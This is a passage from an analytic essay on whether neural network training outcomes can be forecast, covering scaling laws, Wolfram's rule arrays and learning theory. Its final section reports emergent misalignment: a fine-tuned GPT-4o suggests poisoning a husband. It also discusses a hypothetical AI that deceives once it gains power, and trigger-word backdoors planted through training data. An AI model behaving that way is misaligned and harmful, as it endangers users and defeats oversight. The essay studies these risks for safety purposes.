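arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token as the text passes through the network, and computing the gradient takes about twice as much work again. The rule leaves out part of the work of attention, and if a model uses only some of its weights on each token, $N$ counts only those.

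Training a model that uses a trillion weights on each of 20 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. On 50,000 chips that each manage $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, this takes 56 days. Reading the data and writing down the final weights takes only about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps. Training takes nearly six trillion times as many, and no known theorem settles how much of that gap a cleverer method could close for an ordinary run.

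### Seeds, rounding and chaos

Training runs with the same seed can still give different results, because chips round their numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. Subtracting 100 million afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it first and then adding 1 gives 1. When thousands of processors add up their partial results in whatever order they finish, the totals can differ between runs in their last digits, and later updates may magnify the difference.

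Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how far ahead anyone can predict a system that magnifies errors. Leaving out a constant, the limit is

$$H = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\delta}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the initial error, $\delta$ the largest error the forecaster will accept, and $\lambda$ the rate at which errors grow. Suppose errors double every 100 updates and the forecaster accepts an error of 0.01. An initial error of $10^{-7}$ allows about 1,660 updates of accurate prediction. Reducing it to $10^{-16}$, a billion times smaller, allows only about 4,650. Ganguly does not measure $\lambda$ for any training run, however, and describes the application to language models as illustrative rather than empirical.

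Sensitivity to small errors is a different problem from irreducibility. If a forecaster can copy the rounding exactly, there is no initial error, so the formula sets no limit. Otherwise, even repeating the whole run may fail to predict the exact weights. The realistic target is then whatever different runs have in common, and a proof that one exact run has no shortcut would be weak evidence about whether those common features can be predicted.

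### Gradient descent as a computer

Several well-known hardness results about training concern how hard it is to find good weights. They don't address the forecaster's question of where one particular procedure will stop, which may be at bad weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about networks with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, all three of which output only 0 or 1. Deciding whether any weights make such a network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) cites a proof that no algorithm can reach nearly the lowest possible loss on every dataset, even for simple networks.

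Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, proves a more relevant result. Given any network and any program that reads the training data and halts with a list of weights for that network, Welper builds a larger network around the first one. Gradient descent on the larger network carries out the program step by step. If the program runs for n steps, training takes n + 1 updates.

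The construction stores the program in the shape of the loss. For example, the corners $P$, $Q$ and $R$ of a triangle can stand for three states of a machine that should go from $P$ to $Q$ to $R$ and then halt. Near $P$, the loss slopes down toward $Q$ and up toward $R$, so an update from $P$ lands on $Q$. Near $Q$, it slopes down toward $R$. A machine with more states needs a shape with more corners, and extra weights can hold its tape.

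The first update copies the correct answers from the data into the weights, where the program can read them. It also flips a switch, so that later updates affect only the part of the network that runs the program. When the program halts, the last update flips the switch back, and the original network takes its weights from the tape.

Welper gives two versions. For a machine with 10 states and two tapes of 100 cells, the formula for the first version allows added layers up to about $10^{65}$ neurons wide. Welper calls this version questionable, because layers of that size could store the answer to every possible input. The second version needs a width of only about 440, plus room for the labels, but its loss, unlike the first version's, does not fall steadily during training.

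This result implies that no method can predict the outcome of gradient descent for every architecture and dataset in far fewer steps than the stored programs take. Such a method would also predict the outcome of every program far faster than running it, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

But anyone who recognizes the construction of these networks can skip the training and run the program directly. This takes much less computation, because each training update passes numbers through layers hundreds of neurons wide to do what the program does by changing a few symbols. The theorem therefore rules out only shortcuts that are faster than running the program.

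The construction also differs greatly from ordinary training. The architecture contains the program before training starts, and the data only provide its input. The added network uses square roots, products of neurons and operations that block gradients, and no gradient passes through the original network. Welper says the construction is not meant for practical use.

Small changes might also destroy a computation built into a network by hand. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) includes a network that stores a stack of symbols in the digits of a single number. Its most compact version becomes inaccurate after it removes about eight symbols, even with 64-bit numbers. It is not yet known how much the weights of such networks can change before the computation fails, or whether further training on particular inputs would produce shortcuts that the general construction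 lacks.

### Learning from one example at a time

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) gets closer to practice by using the simplest form of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. It proves that if some algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples in polynomial time, a network of polynomial size trained this way can learn that family with almost the same accuracy. The network needs starting weights constructed to make it emulate the algorithm, but constructing them doesn't require knowing which function in the family the examples will come from. The emulation tolerates small errors in every update.

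The main test case is parity. Each input is a string of $n$ bits, and its label depends on whether the number of 1s in a fixed, secret subset of the positions is odd or even. Ordinary algebra recovers the subset from slightly more than $n$ typical examples, so stochastic gradient descent can learn parity from the right starting weights.

Gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs can't learn the parity of an unknown subset of $n$ input bits if its updates contain even a little noise. The labels for any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average contains almost no information about which subset is correct, and the noise hides the little there is. Abbe and Sandon prove this for every network of polynomial size and every choice of starting weights, with limits on the step size and the gradients. If $n$ is large enough, fewer than $2^{n/10}$ updates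 leave the accuracy below $\frac{1}{2} + 2^{-n/10}$. At $n = 300$, $2^{n/10}$ is about a billion.

This second theorem lets us predict what a network will learn without training it. The prediction requires only the network's size, the kind of data and some facts about the training procedure, and it holds however complicated the path of the weights is. If a hazard depended on the network having learned a random parity, the theorem would rule it out for a very large class of architectures. The same paper proves both that training can carry out any efficient learning algorithm and that some training runs will predictably fail.

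The universality theorem is least informative about networks that start from random weights, as most do. Abbe and Sandon show that stochastic gradient descent also fails on parities if enough random noise is added to the starting weights and the updates. They conjecture that ordinary random starting weights are enough to cause failure when the target function has almost no correlation with the output of a random network. Neither they nor Welper shows how hard it is to predict a training run that starts from random weights and learns from photographs or web pages.

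### Wolfram's rule arrays

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram studies learning in systems small enough to draw every step. He begins with an ordinary network of about 100 parameters and simplifies it until only a grid of black and white cells remains. In this "rule array", each cell depends on its neighbors in the row above, as in a cellular automaton, but different positions can use different rules. The first arrays choose between rule 146 and rule 4. Rule 4 makes a cell black only if the cell directly above it is black and has a white neighbor on each side.

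The choices of rule take the place of weights. To train an array, Wolfram changes one choice at random, keeps the change unless it makes the result worse, and repeats. Some later arrays instead use the logical operations And, which gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and Xor, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Make the pattern from one black cell last exactly 50 steps | Solved, with different arrays for different random sequences |
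| Make it last exactly 30 steps, using And and Xor | Solved in one run after 1,705 changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array |
| Learn a step-shaped function, with numbers shown by the position of a black cell | Close to correct after 50,000 changes |
| Learn three-input logical functions that give 0 for three 0s | Apparently always possible |
| Continue a sine wave, using a tiny transformer | Plausible continuation, but failure on a more complicated curve |

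Most of the trained arrays look random, and Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in them. He compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around, instead of shaping bricks to fit. On this view, machine learning picks out irreducible processes that happen to give the right results. Irreducibility also makes the search effectively random, which keeps it from getting stuck.

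The experiments show that a very crude search can succeed without producing anything a person would call a design, but they do not show that the arrays are irreducible. Complicated patterns can have simple shortcuts, as rule 90's pattern does, and Wolfram says only that "we can expect" these processes to be irreducible. An array that runs for 50 steps is also too small to show how the computation needed for prediction grows.

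Much of the complexity may come from the search method. A person can make a pattern last 50 steps by putting a single cell of rule 146 in the right place, but random changes usually don't find this solution. When Wolfram started from a uniform array and always made the most helpful change, training reached a slow but quite mechanical solution to the lifetime task. This shows that successful training doesn't always produce a complicated solution. However, the same method got stuck on the step-shaped function from almost every starting point, so it doesn't work in general.

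There is also some tension with Wolfram's earlier view. Wolfram (2023) argued in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* that data pass through most neural networks only once, which makes the computation too shallow to be irreducible. Data also pass through a rule array only once. But the 2023 argument does not cover training, which feeds the weights back into the next update, perhaps a million times. By that standard, a training run is a better candidate for irreducibility than one pass through the finished network.

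### Power and guarantees

Wolfram draws a general trade-off from the rule arrays. To know in advance and broadly guarantee what a system will do, "we have to set the system up to be computationally reducible", but a system that makes the richest use of computation will be capable of irreducible behavior. The 2023 essay applies this idea to AI safety, arguing that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI will never do anything bad if its behavior or its environment is irreducible.

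Both essays make an exception for "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict even when the rest of the system is irreducible. In one of Wolfram's examples, the leftmost cell is always black. According to the 2023 essay, every irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets. This exception makes the safety conclusion much weaker than the word "never" suggests.

Some results of training the rule arrays can be predicted without running the training. The And and Xor rules both give 0 when both inputs are 0, so an array built only from them always turns an all-white row into another all-white row. Wolfram notes that this limits what such arrays can learn. The limit follows from the architecture alone, so it holds for every training run, whatever the data, the seed and the number of changes.

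Wolfram also describes a procedure that either finds an array of a given size that computes a given function or determines that none exists. If no array of that size computes a particular harmful function, no training run can produce one that does. The procedure can therefore rule out a harmful function in a small architecture before any training, even if every training run is computationally irreducible.

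The guarantee about all-white rows reduces expressive power, since it rules out half of the 256 three-input functions. But any guarantee rules out something, which is a drawback only if somebody wants the excluded behavior, and nobody needs a drug pump that can exceed its safe limit.

In an interview quoted in the forum post *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, Wolfram describes being about to let a language model run its own code on his computer. He considered forbidding it to modify any files, but this would have prevented much useful work. An operating system can enforce that ban however unpredictable the code is, so the trade-off between restricting access and keeping the model useful has little to do with irreducibility.

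Wolfram, in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (2026), is more pessimistic about trained networks and compares them to trained wild animals, about which nobody can be sure of anything. The essay gives good reasons to distrust tests. For example, one four-state Turing machine correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 62 but turns 63 into 72, so testing the first 63 inputs would not have revealed the error.

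The same essay contains a counterexample to the stronger pessimism. A three-color cellular automaton is meant to double the length of a block of cells. It produces a complicated pattern along the way and takes a seemingly random time to settle, yet Wolfram proves that it always doubles the block. The white edge of the pattern can only stay in place or move inward, and the cells inside follow elementary rule 122, under which the pattern never dies out by itself. The edge therefore keeps moving inward until the pattern settles.

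Wolfram argues that there would be no point in running a program if people could completely foresee what it would do. He is right about foreseeing the complete output, but people often run programs when they already know something about the output. Someone who sorts a million names knows beforehand that the result will be in alphabetical order, but still needs the program to produce the list.

### From rule arrays to large networks

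Wolfram's observations about complicated internals do not directly imply that behavior is unpredictable. With the right setup, different random sequences gave different arrays, but nearly all of them computed the step-shaped function accurately. A forecaster who knew the training task could have predicted this behavior without being able to predict any cell of the array.

The forecast is less reliable for inputs unlike the training examples, which each contained one black cell. When Wolfram tried every possible starting row on a trained array, the most common result was a meaningless all-white row, and the next most common were the function's two correct values. Small changes to a starting row could change the result, and Wolfram found no simple description of which rows produced which results. This is a more serious safety concern than the messy internals, because users often give deployed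 models inputs that their developers did not anticipate. Trying every row did show how that array responds to every input, but such a test is impossible for a large language model.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks. They have far more adjustable parts than Wolfram's systems, and gradients guide every update, whereas Wolfram mostly used random changes. Some develop recognizable mechanisms, such as the edge detectors in image models, which is evidence against the claim that training typically produces nothing understandable. But a few recognizable parts don't make the whole network predictable.

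One reader of the interview raised a different objection, to Wolfram's claim that ethical questions, unlike scientific ones, cannot be split into parts that people can study separately. The reader replied that engineers and social scientists also face countless interacting variables and can still estimate the expected results of different choices. This answer is fair for decisions that depend on averages but weaker for decisions about rare disasters.

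To support the claim that training has no shortcut, someone would have to try to predict trained rule arrays with less computation than training requires and see how the failures increase with size, much as Zenil and colleagues did with small Turing machines. Wolfram's essay reports no such attempt.

Wolfram expects some predictable features to become more obvious in larger systems, just as smooth behavior emerges from the molecules of a gas. He points to the smooth curves that developers see when they plot training progress, but doubts that these curves reveal much about the processing inside the network. They may still be enough for a forecaster if they track something people care about in the network's outputs.

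## Predicting averages from architecture and data

Researchers have predicted several things about networks before training them, including the order in which a tiny network learns two patterns and the final loss of GPT-4. Most of these predictions are about averages, and making them takes far less computation than training the network.

### Two multiplied weights

A network with a single weight approaches its answer steadily. If a network instead has two weights that are multiplied together, it can make almost no progress for a long time and then learn quickly, but its whole training run can still be calculated in advance with algebra.

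Suppose the correct answer for a pair of inputs is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and the inputs vary independently around zero with variance 1. The network passes each input through two weights, so it outputs $a_1b_1x_1 + a_2b_2x_2$. For either input, write $u = ab$ for the product of its weights and $s$ for the value this product should reach, which is 1 for the strong pattern and 0.5 for the weak one. If the loss is half the average squared error and the steps are very small, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

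$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-u), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s-u).$$

Weights that start equal stay equal, so $a^2 = b^2 = u$ and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2+b^2)(s-u) = 2u(s-u).$$

Starting from $u_0$, the solution is

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

which reaches half of $s$ at time $\ln(s/u_0 - 1)/2s$. For $u_0 = 0.001$, the formula gives these times:

| Pattern | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned |
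|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ($s = 1$) | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| Weak ($s = 0.5$) | 4.02 | 6.21 | 8.41 |

With a step size of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates, so the network has learned half of the strong pattern after roughly 350 updates and half of the weak one after roughly 620. Progress looks sudden because the growth rate depends on $u$, which is tiny at first. At $t = 2$ the network has learned only 5% of the strong pattern. The formula predicts when the jump that follows will happen, even though an observer might call it emergent.

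The equations also imply that a network starting with $a = b$ can never learn a negative $s$, because the product of its weights stays a square. But if $s = -1$ and the two weights start a millionth apart, the difference grows, and the network is halfway to $-1$ by about $t = 14.5$. Random starting weights are almost never exactly equal, so nobody could rely on this guarantee in practice.

In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues found the same kind of equation in deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLUs. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), the patterns separate this neatly only for suitable inputs and starting weights. Ordinary networks often learn simpler functions first too, but nobody has a general formula for when they learn each one.

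### A mechanics of learning

Simon and 13 colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like this are the beginnings of a theory they call learning mechanics. They concede much of what defenders of irreducibility believe, writing that a theory tracking individual weights in practical systems "seems all but hopeless". Instead, they want to predict coarse aggregate statistics, much as coarse-graining does for cellular automata, and they prefer accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

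They present five lines of evidence, including solvable cases such as deep linear networks and limits in which networks become simpler as they grow. In one limit, the layers become infinitely wide and each weight barely moves during training, so a formula gives the finished network's outputs and its expected error on new inputs. But such networks do not learn new internal features, and the formula often overestimates how much data a real network needs. A small experiment shows how the starting setup determines which kind of learning takes place. A network with 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the smaller network's. When the multiplier was 30, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

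The third line of evidence is a set of simple laws that researchers have found by measurement. One concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature $h$, each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies the error by $1 - \eta h$, so the error grows if $h$ is above $2/\eta$. In the earlier example with a single weight, the curvature is 8, so training would diverge at any step size above 0.25. Large networks have more complicated losses, but when they train on all their data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. A developer who chooses a step size of 0.01 can therefore expect a sharpness near 200 without knowing the weights.

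The fourth is about settings such as the step size, which developers used to retune for every model. Theorists have worked out how to scale these settings with a network's width, so that the best values for a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, stay close to the best values for a wide one. The last is that different networks often learn similar things. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise. This comes close to predicting exact outputs, but the forecaster has to train another network first.

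Some critics object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers have only recently had large, successful networks to measure, and that major sciences also took decades to develop. Others object that the solvable networks are primitive compared with language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but argue that partial theories already help developers choose settings. They also accept that people need a theory of the data as well as of the network.

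They are least convincing when they answer the objection that what matters is a model's high-level behavior. They reply that people can study networks at the levels of physics, biology and psychology, and they place their own work at the level of physics, the farthest from a model's goals and personality. This division is sensible, but it means the theory cannot yet describe a hazard such as "helps a user build a weapon". They also expect the theory to fail for small or handcrafted networks. Welper's networks, which encode a whole program in the shape of their loss, are presumably among these exceptions.

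### Deriving a network's solution from its task

For some simple tasks, theorists have derived much more than an average. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers from 0 to $p-1$ and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. In 2023, Depen Morwani and colleagues worked out which solution a simple network should reach on this task if it has one hidden layer of neurons that square their inputs. They looked for the weights of a given total size that have the largest margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong answer.

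The solution turns numbers into angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the network represents $a$ by the angle $2\pi ka/p$. Squaring lets it multiply, because $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$, and multiplying lets it add angles, because

$$\cos(\theta + \phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi.$$

A possible answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct and lower otherwise.

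With $p = 7$ and only the frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.62, so the margin is 0.38. If the network adds up the scores for frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the right answer gets 3 and every wrong answer gets −0.5. The margin is then 3.5, or about 1.17 per frequency, about three times the margin with frequency 1 alone. Morwani and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution uses every frequency and that each of its neurons handles just one. These wave-like components are called Fourier features.

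If training reaches this solution, we know what the network will output for all $p^2$ pairs of numbers. However, the theorem describes the best weights, which training does not always find. Neel Nanda and colleagues had also found Fourier features in a trained transformer earlier that year, so the derivation explained a known result rather than predicting a new one. Above all, the derivation relies on an exact description of the task, which nobody has for web text.

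### Scaling laws

For large models, the most successful forecasts come from extrapolation. A language model gives a probability $q$ to the token that actually comes next, and its loss is the average of $-\ln q$ over a large body of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used scaling law, which for $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

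$E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. Developers train a series of small models and choose the five constants to fit the results.

Suppose $E$ is 1.7, each of the other terms is 0.2, and both exponents are 0.3. Since $10^{0.3}$ is about 2, using ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens halves both terms and reduces the loss from 2.1 to 1.9. This takes 100 times as much computation. Another factor of 100 reduces the loss only to 1.8.

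OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, based only on the amount of computation, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Both forecasts took much less computation than training GPT-4, a shortcut that irreducibility is supposed to rule out, but each gives only a single average.

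Scaling laws require training small models first, so they do not predict from the architecture and data alone. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can reliably calculate the exponents of realistic networks in advance. Extrapolation can also go badly wrong. As Lourie and colleagues recount, an influential 2020 study concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. A 2022 study found that both should grow at the same rate, so developers had been training their early language models on too little text.

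Lourie and colleagues think that many failures at small scale are simply due to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a poorly tuned one can hide the trend. They trained models with as few as 4 million weights and tried different combinations of settings for each size. With only 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Even with good tuning, though, small errors compound when extrapolated, and the largest model in these tests had only 268 million weights.

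Simon and colleagues mention several possible explanations for why the average loss is so regular when individual skills can appear suddenly. Some of these rely on power laws in the structure of the task. Suppose a network learns a long list of skills one at a time, and skill number $k$ adds $1/k^2$ to the loss until the network learns it. After $n$ skills, the remaining loss is about $1/n$, which is a smooth power law. Each skill still arrives all at once, like the patterns in the two-weight network, but the 101st reduces the remaining loss by only about 1%. This picture would explain both the smooth curve and the surprises that developers report, but nobody has confirmed it for large models.

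### From loss to performance on tasks

Most people care about what a model can do, not about its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see whether performance followed a simple curve as the loss fell. Performance followed one closely on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, it got worse in larger models, rose and then fell, was noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

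The trend also depended on seemingly harmless choices. For one question-answering task, which of two training datasets seemed better depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or computer code. On another task, performance rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in a second, which used some of the same training data but a different number of answer options.

The 39% figure applies to one kind of curve and one collection of models, so the other 61% of tasks may still be predictable. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed curve with a small neural network trained on 9,504 records of how accuracy changed during training. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard curve had an error of 3.56 points,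 even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. The network also predicted ranges meant to contain the true result 80% of the time, and they contained it 77.6% of the time.

This is good evidence that irregular curves can still be predictable. But the method needs data from the first fifth of a run, so the first forecast in a 56-day run would come after about 11 days. A developer can't use it before training to predict what a new architecture will learn.

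In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) use computing power alone to forecast what score is attainable, rather than what a particular model will score. Using thousands of models, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training computation do not exceed. They then checked whether curves fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training recipe could raise any of these limits.

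Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They measured the chance that a model solves a mathematics problem at least once in $k$ attempts, and tried to predict the largest model's results from smaller ones. With 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts were reliable only if the smaller models included one trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's computation. With 10,000 attempts, that threshold rose to about a thirtieth. They also fitted a law based on the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. Its constants were much more stable, and settled even when the fit used only models trained with about a 100,000th of the largest model's computation, but its forecasts were about as accurate overall.

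The 10,000-attempt result matters for safety because it concerns rare events. A model that solves a problem on average once in 10,000 attempts would appear unable to solve it on an ordinary test, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. On these problems, the smaller models used to forecast such rare successes had to be closer in size to the target model.

The two studies led by Lourie are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether loss determines capabilities. The 2026 paper relies on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their architectures differ. The curves can still be irregular. If a skill appears suddenly at a loss of 1.8, it may do so in every model trained on those data, but researchers can't tell this from models with a loss of 2.

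### A break in OpenAI's trend

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's own loss measurements and proposed that developers use them for shared safety standards. The loss, also called log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

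In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 of these models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster relying on the old trend in February would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by November, whereas the new trend gives a fall of nearly 0.12.

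The break does not by itself refute scaling laws, because a trend over time is a cruder forecast. A scaling law predicts performance from computing power and data, assuming that the training method stays the same. A trend over time assumes that developers will keep adding computing power and finding better methods at the usual pace.

The cause of the break is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pre-training, and that once it solved the problem, it applied two years of research and its unused computing power all at once. This fits a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model from about March 2026 combined two years of research. The explanation is plausible, though gw does not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, the old trend partly reflected one company's difficulties,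 and nobody could have predicted from the curve alone when they would end.

Changes in training method can also break the link between loss and ability. The loss describes a model after pre-training, but developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

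Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores at a fixed loss rise about half as fast as those of the best models in that group. The estimate ranges from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models.

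Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes an earlier break, this one in capabilities. Progress sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. So even after the new methods arrived, their effect depended on which average people measured.

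### What an average leaves out

A predicted average limits how often some rare harms can occur. Suppose every harmful answer counts as an error, and a forecaster correctly predicts that a network will err on at most one request in 10,000. Then at most one request in 10,000 can lead to a harmful answer, as long as the requests resemble those in the forecast. The limit no longer applies if people send unusual requests, particularly if they are searching for ones that make the network fail.

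The loss of a language model does not provide even this limit, because it does not count harmful text as an error. If the text contains instructions for making a poison, a model that predicts them accurately has a lower loss. A forecast that the loss will fall is therefore no evidence that the model will become safer, and may mean it will know more about poisons.

Rare behavior also has almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose a hazard involves one token in a million, and one network gives those tokens about 150 times the probability that another does. The networks' losses differ by 5 on these tokens but by only 0.000005 on average. At OpenAI's old rate of progress, the loss fell by more than that in two hours. No forecast of the loss is accurate enough to distinguish the two networks. In the imagined list of skills, the average loss shows roughly how many skills a network has learned,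 but not what the 1,000th one is or whether it is dangerous.

Forecasters can instead predict the rate of a particular harmful behavior, as some researchers now try to do from the training data. They need to know which behavior to look for and, if they extrapolate from small models, to observe it in those models. If a small model shows the behavior once in a million attempts, a test of 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of finding nothing, so forecasters would probably have no trend to extrapolate.

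## Predicting harmful behavior from training data

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a behavior that hardly anyone was looking for. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. It is the best evidence so far that people can read a training dataset and still not know what a model will learn from it.

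### The insecure-code experiment

The fine-tuning dataset had 6,000 examples, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Each paired an ordinary request, such as writing a function that copies a file, with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labeled the code as insecure. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to rate its own alignment, it answered 40 out of 100, so they investigated further. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but when they told it they'd had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze.

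After the extra training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set of 48 (set sizes from Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Without that training, it almost never gave such answers.

Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, described two control experiments in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team removed the security flaws from the code, the misalignment disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example to teach a computer security class. The second result is a serious problem for screening training data by looking for bad content, because the original data and the second control both contain insecure code. They differ in what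 the code implies about the assistant that wrote it.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result, and those researchers did not expect it. When some readers later called the result obvious, Evans cited the survey in a reply that *On Emergent Misalignment* reproduces. Evans calls the survey "little", but it is better evidence than what people remember expecting. It shows that researchers' intuition failed, though not that every possible method would have.

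Once people knew about emergent misalignment, they could produce it on purpose. Researchers at Imperial College London soon got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27%, 35% and 27% for models trained on these three subjects. The size of the effect was harder to predict. GPT-4o mini trained on insecure code showed no misalignment unless asked for code. Evans says that repeating the same training on the same data produces models that are misaligned to different degrees.

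Developers have also missed the effect in their own models. According to Evans, Anthropic trained some internal models to answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure their capabilities. These models turned out to be somewhat malicious, which Anthropic had not intended.

### Endlessly many rules that fit the data

Arvan (2025), a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that researchers can never know which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves. Arvan compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until midnight on January 1, 2026, when the model gains power over humanity, and to lie after that. Everything a model did before that date would fit both rules equally well, and there are endlessly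 many rules of the second kind.

Arvan's problem is a version of philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, or drawing general conclusions from limited cases. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The puzzle has nothing to do with computability, and a faster computer would not help solve it. Rice's theorem and irreducibility are obstacles even for someone who has a program's complete code, whereas Arvan's problem arises for someone who has only observations, even if the program is two lines long and easy to understand.

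Arvan's argument that finite evidence cannot settle how a system will behave later applies equally to bridges, medicines and people, so it is not a reason to doubt AI safety research in particular. Arvan recommends controlling AI as societies control people, through policing and social practices that deter misbehavior, but the evidence that deterrence works is also finite. The argument also leaves out how likely training is to produce each rule a network could learn. There may be infinitely many rules that would lead it to misbehave later, but that does not make any of them probable.

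The example with the date is also weak because a finished network's weights are fixed. It can change its behavior at midnight only if something in its input reveals the time, and testers can give it a false date. But they can't try every possible trigger. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) describes models trained on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The models showed the malicious trait when the trigger was present and very little of it otherwise. Tests without the trigger would have missed this, but anyone who read the training data would have seen it.

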